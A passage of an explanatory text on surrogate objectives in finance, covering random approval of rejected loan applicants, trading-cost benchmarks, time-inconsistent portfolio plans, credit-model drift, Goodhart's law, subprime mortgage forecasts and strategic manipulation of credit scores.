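A lender can estimate the default rate for all its applicants much more precisely if it accepts a small random sample of those it would otherwise reject. If LendingClub had accepted a random 1% of its rejected applicants in 2012, it would have made 3,373 extra loans. Without those loans, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere between 2.2% and 88.6%. With them, LendingClub could have estimated it to within about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the default rate in the sample. This requires no assumption about how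 rejected applicants differ from accepted ones, but the estimate applies only to loans on the terms the sample received.

The cost depends on how risky the applicants really are. Take the earlier example of a one-year loan of £10,000 at 8%, where the lender pays 4% for funding and loses £6,000 if the borrower defaults. If rejected applicants have a 16% risk of default, the expected result of each loan is

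0.84 × £800 − 0.16 × £6,000 − £400 = −£688

An experiment with 500 such loans would lose about £344,000, and some 80 borrowers would default, which could harm them. The experiment would measure the default rate to within about three percentage points. If the applicants' default risk turned out to be 3%, each loan would instead earn £196, and a lender that had been rejecting 10,000 such people a year would learn that it was giving up almost £2 million a year. The lender could reduce the cost of the experiment by making smaller loans, but people might not repay a £1,000 loan at the same rate as a £10,000 one.

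The lender could also give riskier applicants a lower chance of acceptance. When it analyses the results, it has to weight each accepted applicant by one divided by that chance, so someone who had a 1% chance counts as 100 people. As the chance approaches zero, the estimate depends mostly on a few borrowers and becomes very imprecise. Applicants with no chance of acceptance can't be represented at all.

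When Mansouri revealed about 16% of the hidden labels in the LendingClub test, choosing the applicants whose labels mattered most to the bounds removed 61% of the remaining uncertainty, while choosing applicants at random removed 16%. But this measure doesn't count what a random choice reveals about the labels that stay hidden, which is its main advantage. The test also revealed the outcomes of loans that LendingClub had already made, whereas a real lender would have to make new loans and risk the losses.

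A lender that uses data only on accepted applicants can also misjudge whether its decisions are fair. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of acceptance in every group. Among accepted applicants, the acceptance rate is always 100%, so the lender would find no disparity even if it had turned away many good borrowers from one group.

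### The price without one's own order

Traders face a similar problem in measuring what their own orders cost them. A large purchase tends to push the price up, an effect known as market impact. To measure it, the trader would have to compare the price paid with the price that would have held without the order, which nobody can observe once the order has been placed.

The finance scholar André Perold proposed a practical benchmark in 1988, called implementation shortfall. It is the difference between the result of the actual trades and the result of a paper portfolio that buys everything immediately at the price when the manager decided to trade. Suppose a fund decides to buy 10,000 shares at £20.00. It buys 8,000 at an average of £20.10 before the price reaches £20.40, and gives up on the other 2,000. Leaving out fees, its shortfall is

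8,000 × £0.10 + 2,000 × £0.40 = £1,600

The second term is the gain the fund missed on the shares it failed to buy. Without it, a trading program could make its costs look low by skipping every difficult purchase.

Implementation shortfall can be calculated because the price at the time of the decision is on record. But it combines market impact with price changes that would have happened anyway. If the shares would have risen by 10p to £20.10 on news about the company, the fund's purchases at £20.10 had no impact on average. If the price would otherwise have fallen to £19.95, the average impact was 15p.

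Averaging over many orders removes this ambiguity only if the other price changes cancel out. They often don't, because funds try to buy shares that are about to rise. A fund could get a cleaner estimate by randomly delaying some of its orders and comparing price changes with and without its own trading. Like random approval, this costs money, because some delayed orders will miss a good price.

Another common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in a period, weighted by the number of shares in each:

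VWAP = Σ (price × shares) / Σ shares

A buyer who pays less than VWAP seems to have traded well. But the buyer's own trades are part of the average. If they make up a share q of the volume, then

buyer's average − VWAP = (1 − q) × (buyer's average − everyone else's average)

A buyer who pays 10p more than everyone else therefore seems, measured against VWAP, to have paid only 9p too much if its share of the volume, q, is 10%, and 5p too much if q is 50%. If the buyer makes up all the volume, q is 1 and the difference is zero, however far the price moved. A fund that made up all the volume, drove a share from £20 to £22 and paid an average of £21 would match VWAP, but its implementation shortfall would be £1 a share, or 5%.

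The formula understates the problem, because a large buyer also raises the prices other people pay. Software that minimises the gap to VWAP can therefore choose a large, rapid purchase that costs the fund far more than a slower one would have.

### Following rejected trades

When trading software rejects an asset, the firm can usually still look up what happened to the price, because the asset continues to trade. A lender gets no repayment record from a borrower it rejects.

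Kamat applies this idea to software that trades newly launched crypto tokens on the Solana blockchain. In less than nine days in April 2026, the software's filters rejected 457 tokens a total of 2,997 times. A separate program recorded the tokens' later prices. Kamat could match 1,455 of the rejections, or 48.55%, to later prices recorded under the same reason for rejection.

The missing half is not a random sample, because the match rate differed between filters. It was 72% for one filter and 33% for the filter that rejected the most. In an October 2026 note, Kamat corrects the paper's earlier account of how the data were collected and attributes the gaps to the tracking program. The program started late and missed the first 731 rejections. It could track a single rejection of each token at a time, and whenever the filters turned the same token down again, it stopped following the previous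 case. It also followed each record for at most one day, whereas the earlier account gave 8.6 days.

Even complete price records would not show whether the software was right to reject a token. Kamat measures how the price moved after the rejection but reports no profit or loss for the rejected trades, because a real order would have changed the price and might not have gone through in full.

This matters most for small, new tokens. Many of them trade through a pool of tokens and cash, using a formula that keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds $20,000 in cash, someone who spends $2,000 on tokens pays an average of 10% more than the quoted price before fees and raises the price by 21%. If that purchase was never made, the price record cannot show how other traders would have reacted to the jump, or what the buyer could later have sold for.

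The firm could learn more by making a few of the rejected trades, chosen at random, with small amounts of money. It would then see real purchases and sales, but it could infer little from a $50 order about how the market would respond to one of $2,000.

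## Objectives that change over time

A lender that accepts some applicants at random can observe outcomes that would otherwise be missing, but those outcomes will only guide later decisions if its measures still match its goal. The portfolio that an automated adviser chose for a client's savings last year could be wrong for her now for any of three reasons. She may have become more cautious. The adviser's objective may favour one plan today and another next year, even if she has not changed. Or her goal may be the same, but the measure that stands in for it has become a worse guide.

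### When the client changes

Automated advisers typically ask clients to fill in a questionnaire and turn the answers into a number for risk aversion, γ. Suppose the adviser then maximises

expected gain − (γ/2) × variance of the gain

If shares return 4% a year more than cash on average, with a volatility of 20%, the best amount to hold in shares is 1/γ, where γ is the client's risk aversion. A client with a γ of 1/50,000 should hold £50,000. If she becomes twice as risk-averse, she should hold £25,000. An adviser that leaves her at £50,000 incurs a regret of £500 a year, and under her new preferences that holding is no better than owning no shares.

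The evidence on how much people's risk tolerance changes is mixed. Claudia Sahm (2012), in *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, studied how about 12,000 older Americans answered questions about hypothetical gambles between 1992 and 2002. Lasting differences between people accounted for over 70% of the systematic variation in risk tolerance, although it also changed with age and the state of the economy. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2018), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, surveyed clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 crisis and found that the clients had become substantially more risk-averse. The researchers suspect that fear was a cause. In their laboratory experiment, people who had watched a horror film valued a gamble 27% less than people who had not.

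A questionnaire may therefore be a fair guide to how cautious a client is compared with other people, but not to whether she has changed. A new answer after a crash could reflect a lasting change, a passing fear or a careless reply. If the adviser acts on it at once, it will sell shares after they have fallen, and the client may want them back a few months later. If the adviser never asks again, it will miss real changes. It could ask twice, some months apart, before making a large change to her portfolio that nothing else in her circumstances explains. But this gives her earlier preferences priority over her current ones for those months, and she may object.

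### Why the best plan can stop being best

An investor can come to reject her own plan even if her preferences stay the same. Suppose she has £100 and scores every plan by the mean of her final wealth minus a tenth of its variance. In the first year she can hold cash, which earns nothing, or buy a fund that is equally likely to gain £14 or lose £2. In the second year she can hold cash or take a bet that is equally likely to win £7 or lose £3.

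Her best plan today is to buy the fund and take the bet only if the fund loses money. She then ends with £114 half the time, £105 a quarter of the time and £95 a quarter of the time. The mean is £107 and the variance is 61.5, so the plan scores 100.85. Holding cash for both years scores 100, and buying the fund without ever betting scores 99.60.

Now suppose the fund loses, leaving her with £98. If she takes the bet, she will have £105 or £95, which scores 100 − 2.5 = 97.5. Keeping the £98 scores 98. Declining is now the better choice under the same scoring rule, even though the loss was one of the two results she had planned for.

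The conflict comes from how variance adds up. If X is her final wealth, then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | first-year result)] + Var(E[X | first-year result])

Planning to bet after a loss raises the first term from 0 to 12.5. But it also raises her expected wealth after a loss from £98 to £100, closer to the £114 she has after a gain, which reduces the second term from 64 to 49. Once the first year is over, she knows its result, so the second term is zero whether or not she bets. After a loss, the bet then adds £2 to her expected wealth, but the penalty for the extra variance is 2.5.

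Mathematicians describe this as a failure of Bellman's principle, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to remain optimal at every later date. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (Björk, Khapko and Murgoci, 2016) points out that without this principle it is unclear what "optimal" means, because the answer depends on the starting date. Regret is also ambiguous, because it depends on which year's score is used. Taking the bet after a loss has a regret of 0.5 by the second-year score, and buying the fund and then declining the bet has a regret of 1.25 by the first-year score.

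Changing preferences can cause the same kind of conflict under other objectives. In *A Multi Period Equilibrium Pricing Model* (2012), inconsistency arises only from changes in risk aversion. Under a mean-variance objective, the conflict arises even when the risk-aversion parameter γ is constant.

### Committing to the plan or planning for later choices

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz distinguished three ways of behaving when plans conflict over time (reviewed in *Who Are I*, He and Zhou, 2021). An investor can commit to her first plan, choose again each year without foreseeing the conflict, or foresee her later choices and allow for them now.

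| Behaviour | First year | Second year, after a loss | First-year score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the first plan | Buys the fund | Takes the bet | 100.85 |
| Does not foresee the conflict | Buys the fund | Declines the bet | 99.60 |
| Plans for her later choice | Holds cash | No loss occurs | 100.00 |

The investor who does not foresee the conflict buys the fund because she expects to bet if she loses, but after a loss she declines the bet. An investor who foresees the conflict knows she would decline, so she avoids the fund.

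Commitment is bound to come first in this table because the table uses the first year's score. According to He and Zhou, no common standard can rank the three. Foresight does not always help, either. They cite work by O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) in which people who know they overvalue immediate rewards can act too early and end up worse off than people who overvalue them without knowing it.

Software can carry out a committed plan if its designers give it a fixed target. The investor could tell it to minimise the expected squared distance between her final wealth and £112. After a loss, the average squared distance is 169 with the bet and 196 without it, so the software takes the bet. After a gain, it is 41 with the bet and 4 without, so the software declines. The target reproduces her first plan and gives consistent instructions in both years. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency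 in the mean-variance problem*, also reformulate the problem to solve it step by step, and obtain an optimal solution that satisfies Bellman's principle. Whether a plan counts as inconsistent thus depends partly on what the later decision-maker keeps from the earlier one.

The alternative is for investors to plan around the choices they will make later. Basak and Chabakauri worked this out for continuous trading in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* (2010). Björk, Khapko and Murgoci, who generalise the approach, treat the investor at each date as a separate player in a game. Each player controls only that date's trades and takes the later players' strategies as given. The solution is an equilibrium, a strategy from which no player wants to depart.

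In continuous time, a trade that lasts for a single instant has no effect on wealth. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci therefore let each player control a short interval of length h. They divide the gain from departing from the strategy by h and require that this ratio not be positive as h shrinks to zero. They warn that a problem may have several equilibria, and that the strategy may not be a maximum if the ratio is exactly zero.

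For an investor who maximises expected final wealth minus γ/2 times its variance, the equilibrium amount in shares at time t is

u(t) = (α − r) / (γσ²) × e^(−r(T − t))

Here α is the expected return on shares, σ is their volatility, r is the interest rate and T is the final date. With the earlier figures and an interest rate of 3%, the client should hold about £37,000 in shares ten years before T, rising to £50,000 at T.

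The client's wealth does not appear in the formula, so someone with $100 would buy the same dollar amount of shares as someone with $100 million. Björk, Murgoci and Zhou (2014) object to this in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization with State-Dependent Risk Aversion*. They propose dividing γ by current wealth, which makes the amount in shares proportional to wealth. This is more realistic, but the client's objective then changes whenever her wealth does. That is a further source of inconsistency, which the investor in their model also has to allow for.

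Designers can also obtain the equilibrium strategy by optimising a simpler objective. For constant γ, Björk and colleagues (2016) show that the same strategy is optimal for an investor whose objective penalises the risk she takes at each moment instead of the variance of her final wealth. In the two-year example, penalising each year's risk separately lowers the original plan's score from 100.85 to 99.35. Cash still scores 100, so the investor chooses it from the start and has no reason to change her mind.

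Whether to commit to a plan or allow for later changes depends on who can change it. A pension fund that owes a fixed sum on a fixed date might reasonably commit to a target. A client who can overrule her adviser at any time is harder to hold to a plan, particularly if it requires her to take a bet just after she has lost money. Her adviser would do better to plan for the choices she is likely to make.

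### A fixed label and a changing default rate

A lender's goal can stay the same while the relation between its data and its surrogate changes. Suppose a lender keeps the same definition of default for years, but the default rate rises. The lender needs to know whether its model still ranks borrowers correctly, whether the predicted probabilities are now too low, or whether the characteristics that signal risk have changed.

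In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities. They trained three types of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The recorded default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. They set their tests, thresholds and rules of interpretation before looking at the results, which made it harder to fit an explanation to the data afterwards.

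The models ranked borrowers by risk about as well on loans from 2016 as on held-out loans from 2013. The chance that a model scored a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid was 61–65% on the 2013 loans and 62–66% on the 2016 loans. New models trained on 2016 loans did only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points better on the same test loans, so the old models had missed little that these methods could learn.

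Predicted and actual default rates differed by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Shoeibi and colleagues then multiplied every borrower's predicted odds of default by the same constant, which removed 64–93% of the error.

A good ranking would not protect a lender from errors of this kind. Moving a default rate from 15.6% to 23.3% multiplies the odds by about 1.64. The same change in odds would turn a predicted risk of 20% into a true risk of 29%. In the earlier example of a £10,000 loan at 24%, the lender would expect a profit of £320 but lose about £440.

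The audit cannot show why the recorded default rate rose, because the dataset includes only loans with a final outcome and nobody has documented when outcomes stopped being collected. Suppose 15 of every 100 borrowers default in both years. If the data for 2016 ended after all 15 had defaulted but while 35 others were still repaying, those 35 would be excluded and the recorded rate would be 15/65, or 23%. The old model's probabilities would still be correct, and a lender that raised them would turn away good borrowers. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest considering recalibration before retraining the model, but a lender should first check for missing loans. It would also need recent labels, since the shift in the audit used outcomes from 2016 that a lender would not have had at the time.

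Smaller changes in the relation between inputs and default could have escaped the audit. To test its sensitivity, Shoeibi and colleagues altered some of the 2016 labels according to the borrowers' debts and credit scores. Changing 1.5% or 4.6% of the labels produced no clear signal, and changing 9.2% produced a clear signal for only one of the three types of model. In another check, the links between individual numeric inputs and default had changed about 2.5 times as much as expected from random variation, which was a borderline result.

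The audit also takes the default label as given. If lenders began offering payment holidays, fewer borrowers in difficulty might count as defaulters. A model could then still predict the label well, even though the label had become a worse measure of hardship. Borrowers who learn what a lender rewards can also weaken the link between the label and hardship.

### Choosing a surrogate every two weeks

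An investment firm could respond to changing markets by changing its surrogate objective. *Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards and LLM Oversight for Financial Decision-Making* (Sakurai, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, DOSS, that chooses between three objectives: high returns, low downside risk, and a measure similar to the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their volatility. The rest of the investment software stays the same.

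The test of DOSS covered 61 decision points, two weeks apart. At each one, a simple classifier uses statistics on recent returns to predict which objective will give the best results over the next six months. It learns only from those of the last 30 decision points whose six-month results are already known, which leaves about 18. If the probabilities of its top two choices differ by less than 0.2, DOSS defaults to downside risk, which happened 41% of the time.

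Sakurai and colleagues define the score as the share of decision points at which the chosen objective came within 0.02 of the best of the three. DOSS scored 0.563, compared with 0.524 for always using downside risk, the best fixed objective. The classifier alone, without the fallback, scored 0.519, slightly worse than never switching. A language model that chose the objective directly scored 0.517.

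These figures are weak evidence because they do not fit the paper's own definition. Sakurai and colleagues also report a score of 0.615 for an "oracle" that knows the future and always picks the best objective, which by definition should score exactly 1. Each score should also be a whole number of successes divided by 61. DOSS would score 0.557 with 34 successes and 0.574 with 35, so it could not score 0.563. Either the published figures measure something other than what the paper describes, or they contain an error.

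Even if the figures are correct, they rest on limited evidence. The 61 six-month periods overlap heavily and together cover less than three years, which is only long enough for five separate periods. Sakurai and colleagues also tried five thresholds on the same data, and 0.2 gave the best result. At 0.4, DOSS scored 0.516, which is lower than the score of the best fixed objective.

The fallback may still be a sensible precaution, since it lets a firm that is unsure which surrogate is best avoid needless switching. But DOSS can only help an investor whose true objective stays the same. To label one of the three objectives as the best, the firm must already have a way of valuing the results. If the client has become more cautious, the firm cannot learn this from recent market returns and will have to ask her.

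## People who respond to the surrogate

A recession can make any surrogate outdated, and so can people who change their behaviour because they know a firm is using it. If a lender starts rewarding regular savings deposits, some customers will move the same £50 in and out of a savings account, making it harder for the lender to identify careful savers.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, while he was working at the Bank of England. Economists had estimated a fairly stable relation in which people and firms held less money when interest rates rose. In 1971 the authorities lifted their ceilings on bank lending and planned to control the growth of money through interest rates instead. But the banks, now free to compete, raised the rates they paid on deposits along with the rates they charged on loans. Higher rates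 therefore gave people less reason to reduce their deposits, and the money supply grew much faster than the equations predicted.

Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is a stronger claim because it leaves out "tend to".

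In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the models used to compare government policies. Economists estimated these models under one policy and used them to predict the effects of another, although people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. Suppose households have always spent 90p of each extra pound of income, because most increases in their income were permanent. A government that makes a single payment of £500 might expect them to spend £450. They may spend much less, because they know the payment will not recur.

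Goodhart's law concerns a measure that somebody is trying to control, while the Lucas critique applies even when nobody has a target, as with the households. The critique also depends on people revising their plans, whereas a regularity can collapse under Goodhart's law for other reasons, including some that involve no human response. Lucas's argument suggests a remedy. If economists model what people want and know, they can work out how people would behave under the new policy.

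Automated decisions can fail in the same way. A lender fits a model to records from a time when nobody was acting on its predictions, to estimate how likely default is for each set of inputs x. Once the lender uses the model, people have a reason to change x, or to change who ends up with a given x. The borrowers with a given x are then a different group, with a different risk of default. This is concept drift caused by the lender's use of the model.

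### Subprime mortgages

People other than those a model scores can respond to it. In the American market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, the lenders responded. The share of new subprime loans that they sold to investors, a practice known as securitisation, rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that these sales changed what lenders wanted to know about borrowers. Investors could check hard information, such as a credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the house), but not soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that the borrower was about to lose a job. Investors therefore paid only for hard information, and a lender that planned to sell a loan had little reason to spend money on interviewing the borrower.

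A default model can become inaccurate when a lender stops interviewing applicants, even if nobody manipulates their credit score. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score. Eighty have a 5% risk of default, the other 20 have a 35% risk, and a loan officer can tell them apart by interviewing them. While the lender holds interviews, it lends only to the first 80, so its records show a 5% default rate at that score. When it stops, it lends to all 100, and the default rate rises to 11%. The model still predicts 5% because it was trained only on applicants who had passed an interview.

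The 2009 draft reports that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, so lenders were basing their prices much more on hard information. It also reports that a default model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 predicted too few defaults in every later year. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did.

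The gap was even wider for later loans. The table shows the actual default rate minus the predicted rate, in percentage points, for three versions of the model.

| Loans issued in | Fitted once, to 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues say that about half of the error remains when they account for house prices. They are comparing the last two columns, where 59% remains for 2005 and 40% for 2006. Relative to the original model's error, only a third remains for 2005 and a quarter for 2006. However, the refitted model was trained partly on loans made after lenders changed their behaviour, so refitting may have removed part of the effect under study. Lenders also could not have refitted the model this quickly, because the two-year outcomes of loans made in 2004 were not known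 until 2006.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) published the study as a journal article, also called *The failure of models that predict failure*. Its abstract kept both findings but gave no percentages, so the percentages come from the draft. The explanation also changed slightly, from lenders no longer collecting soft information in the draft to lenders ignoring whatever they do not have to report to investors in the article's abstract, even if it is relevant to the borrower's risk.

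### Other explanations for the failed forecasts

Falling house prices are the most obvious rival explanation. They cannot explain the errors for loans made up to 2004, because the national index did not show a two-year fall until August 2007. For the 2005 and 2006 loans, the control for house prices gave the model an advantage, since it used price changes that nobody could have known when the loans were made. But the model was fitted to years in which prices mostly rose, so it may have underestimated the effect of a fall. It also used state averages, which can hide sharp local falls. House prices may therefore account for more of the error than the table suggests.

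The spread of interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score shrank by about 7% a year for scores below 600 and by 2.5% a year for higher scores. Selling loans also made it cheaper for lenders to raise money, which could have led them to accept riskier borrowers. But then the spread should have grown, because lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more.

Borrowers could have inflated their scores before applying, and an inflated score should fall soon after the loan. If inflated scores explained the model's errors, which were largest for low scores, then low scores should have fallen most often. In a second dataset, Rajan and colleagues found instead that high scores were more likely to fall.

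The errors follow the pattern that missing soft information would produce. They were larger for borrowers with low scores and, from 2003 onwards, for those who supplied little proof of income or assets. A model fitted to earlier loans with little documentation had an average error close to zero for loans made in 1999 and 2000, before selling loans became so common. But the study has no data on how many loans each lender sold, so it mainly compares years, and much else about the market changed over the same period.

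*Securitization and Mortgage Default* (Elul, 2015) compares loans that lenders sold to private investors with similar loans that they kept. Among prime borrowers, who have good credit records, adjustable-rate loans became delinquent at a 30% higher rate if the lender had sold them. In the baseline estimates for subprime loans, however, the loans that lenders sold had lower default rates.

This is evidence against the soft-information account but does not refute it. In Rajan and colleagues' model, a lender does not know which loans it will have to keep, so it stops checking any of them, and the loans it keeps are as risky as the ones it sells. That would explain equal default rates, but not lower default rates among the sold loans. Those may be lower because some of the worst loans failed before their lenders could sell them.

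### What faking an input does to a prediction

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the simpler case in which people change their own inputs. The lender has historical data that nobody has faked, and it announces its model. Future customers then decide how much to fake their inputs.

Let x be a customer's true input, a the amount she adds by faking, β₀ the model's intercept and β the weight on the input. Faking costs her (c/2)a², so each extra unit costs more than the last. If she values the prediction in pounds, she chooses the a that maximises

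β₀ + β(x + a) − (c/2)a²

One more unit of faking adds β to her prediction and ca to her costs, so she stops when a = β/c. Her prediction is then too high by

β × a = β²/c

With several inputs, the total bias is the sum of β²/c over all of them. The weight β is squared because a larger weight both encourages more faking and increases the effect of each faked unit. An input with a negative weight also adds to the bias, because customers understate it.

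Suppose a lender gives each customer an annual discount equal to the value it expects from her. It has found that this value is £40 plus £6 for each savings deposit she made in the past year. If c is £2, every customer makes 6/2 = 3 fake deposits, which cost her £9 and raise her discount by £18. A customer with five real deposits gets £88 instead of £70. If the weight on each deposit were £12, customers would make six fake deposits and the bias would be £72, four times as large.

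To correct this, the lender can work out how much faking each candidate set of weights would cause, add that faking to its historical data, and choose the weights that best fit the adjusted data. In this example, the weight stays at £6 and the intercept falls from £40 to £22. The customer reports eight deposits and gets £22 + £48 = £70, the right amount.

She still makes the three fake deposits, because her discount would fall to £52 if she stopped. Every customer therefore spends £9 on faking, and none of them gains. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a lender concerned only with accuracy will use larger weights than a planner who also counted these costs. Averaging two models can reduce these costs. If one model puts a weight of £6 on savings deposits and the other puts £6 on bill payments that are just as costly to fake, the average puts £3 on each, and each customer's faking costs fall from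 £9 to £4.50.

The right correction depends on what deters customers from faking. For reported income, the deterrent may depend on the percentage by which a customer exaggerates. In this version of the model, customers inflate x by a proportion β/c, so the lender should reduce the weight instead of the intercept. If the right weight for honest reports is 6 and c = 8, the lender should use a weight of 4. Customers then exaggerate by 4/8 = 50%, so the lender correctly predicts 4 × 1.5x = 6x.

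### Stable rules and optimal rules

These corrections are exact only if the lender knows what faking costs and everyone faces the same cost. Suppose half of the customers have no spare money and so cannot make fake deposits. At a weight of £6, faking still raises the predictions for the other half by £18. The lender can lower the intercept by the average bias of £9, but its predictions will then be £9 too high for the customers who fake and £9 too low for those who cannot. To reduce these errors, it has to put less weight on deposits.

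It could try to find the right weight by retraining its model as new records arrive. Juan Perdomo and his co-authors studied this process in 2020 under the name performative prediction, which covers any case where using a model changes the data that the model predicts. Let D(θ) be the cases that arise when the lender uses the rule θ. They distinguish two kinds of rule:

- A stable rule has the lowest average loss on the cases that it produces itself. If θ is stable, no other rule does better on D(θ), so retraining gives the same rule again.
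- An optimal rule has the lowest average loss when the lender judges each rule θ on its own cases, D(θ).

The savings example shows how these can differ. Suppose the number of real deposits varies between customers with a standard deviation of two. For a weight β and the best intercept, the mean squared error is

4(6 − β)² + β⁴/16

The first term is the cost of giving real deposits too little weight. The second comes from the gap between customers who can fake deposits and those who cannot. (The formula leaves out differences in value that have nothing to do with deposits.)

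| How the lender chooses the weight | Weight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the honest data | £6.00 | £9.00 |
| Retrains until the rule is stable | £4.54 | £5.92 |
| Allows for the faking each weight would cause | £4.00 | £5.66 |

Retraining moves the lender's weight from £6.00 to £3.84, then £4.88, then £4.37, and eventually to £4.54. The final weight is much better than £6.00, but it isn't the best. A lender that starts with the optimal weight of £4.00 will also move away from it if it retrains. Based on its latest records, it would expect a weight of £4.80 to reduce the typical error to £5.37. But once it makes the change, customers fake more deposits, and the error rises to £6.24. To benefit from the optimal rule, the lender has to keep using it even though another looks better in its own data.

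Retraining may never settle. Perdomo and his co-authors proved that it converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the rule. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018, revised 2023), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight simulate a case where the response is too strong for retraining to converge. A standard model has a mean squared error of 0.27 on its training data and 3,961 once people respond. With retraining, the weight on the input that is easiest to fake swings between high and low, and is still swinging after 1,000 rounds. A rule that allows for faking has an error of 9.16 on data without faking, but only 1.94 once people respond.

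Performative prediction also covers responses other than faking. Suppose a lender charges more to people it considers risky, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. Suppose also that the actual default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. If the lender starts with a prediction of 4% and keeps retraining its model, its predictions will rise and settle at 8%. They will then match the actual default rate, but half of the defaults will be a result of the predictions.

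### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues studied 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test a rule that accounts for faking. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built a similar app that paid people for appearing to have some characteristic, such as a high income.

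In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. The same payment had 49 times as large an effect on the number of texts people sent as on the number of people they called during working hours. Some people also changed their behaviour much more easily than others.

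The researchers then built two rules for predicting income. The standard rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. The robust rule, which accounted for faking, cut the weight on outgoing texts by about three-quarters but the weight on calls by only an eighth. In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the rules and randomly chose whether the app would disclose it and provide a calculator for working out the reward.

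The table shows the typical gap between what the rule paid and what it should have paid, given the participant's income.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Disclosed | $3.68 | $3.48 |

When participants knew the rule, the robust version was about 5% more accurate. The difference is small partly because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so both rules made large errors unrelated to faking. Each cell also contains only 74 to 90 weekly observations.

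The results for all the characteristics together are stronger. In the 2023 revision, disclosure worsened the standard rules' performance by 17% and the robust rules' by 6%. In a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the figures are 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The robust rules lose less in both versions, although the size of their advantage is uncertain.

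These results may not apply to credit. The experiment did not measure repayment, and the rewards were about as large as a typical Kenyan digital loan, then around $5. With more money at stake, people might share advice or pay someone to improve their scores, which would make faking easier than it was in the experiment. A lender could instead drop every input that is easy to fake, but in the researchers' simulations this sometimes made predictions worse, because some of those inputs were useful.

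### Whether secrecy helps

Keeping the standard rule secret protected it from manipulation in Kenya, at least for a week at a time. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes were not statistically significant.

But a determined person can discover a secret rule by experimenting. Björkegren and colleagues recount a press report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender's decisions for several months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy therefore works better against ordinary customers than against the people who can do the most damage. Secrecy may also make the first failure worse, because a lender that has seen little faking has no data on how people will respond once they learn the rule.

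Secrecy also harms honest customers, who cannot find out what would make them better risks. The EU's data protection law limits how much a lender can hide, because it gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Kenyan results suggest that a lender can disclose its rule without losing much performance. In the 2023 revision, replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one reduced performance by less than 8%, and for income the disclosed robust rule was slightly more accurate. A lender could also keep the robust rule secret, which would give it some protection if the rule leaked.

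None of this would have helped investors in subprime mortgages much. Lenders had to give them the hard information and could see from the prices which characteristics investors valued.

### When a response is a real improvement

A customer who learns that a lender rewards savings deposits might start saving. The lender's model assigns £6 to each deposit because past customers were worth £6 more for each extra deposit they made. Part of that £6 may arise because careful people save more, and part because savings help people to repay. Only the second part applies to a customer who makes extra deposits for the reward.

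Let k be the amount that an extra deposit really adds to a customer's value. She makes β/c extra deposits, each of which earns her β and is worth k, so the bias becomes

(β − k) × β/c

If k is zero, the deposits are pure gaming and the bias is £18, as before. If k is £2, her three extra deposits are worth £6 and the bias is £12. If k is £6, the deposits are worth £18, so there is no bias and the lender benefits from her response.

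The lender usually can't estimate k from historical data, because the data combine the two parts. It could offer a random group of customers a bonus for saving and see whether they default less often than the others, although it would have to wait for the results. It could also restrict its model to inputs it believes affect repayment, such as existing debt, so that customers who want a better score have to become better risks. The model would then lose inputs that predict default without causing it, such as how long someone has lived at the same address, and would probably become less accurate.

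Even pure gaming can make a measure more informative. Suppose the customers most likely to repay can easily set up automatic payments, while the others risk an overdraft fee each time a payment fails. If the lender rewards automatic payments, the first group will adopt them and most of the second will not, so automatic payments will predict repayment better than before. Björkegren and colleagues' method puts more weight on such behaviour. But some people with irregular incomes who would have repaid will now look like bad risks.

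A real reduction in default risk can also conflict with what the lender wants. A customer who skips meals to make her savings deposits may be more likely to repay, in which case k is positive and a higher score is accurate. But the bank's true objective in the credit card example included avoiding harm to customers, and by that standard her response could be worse than faking.

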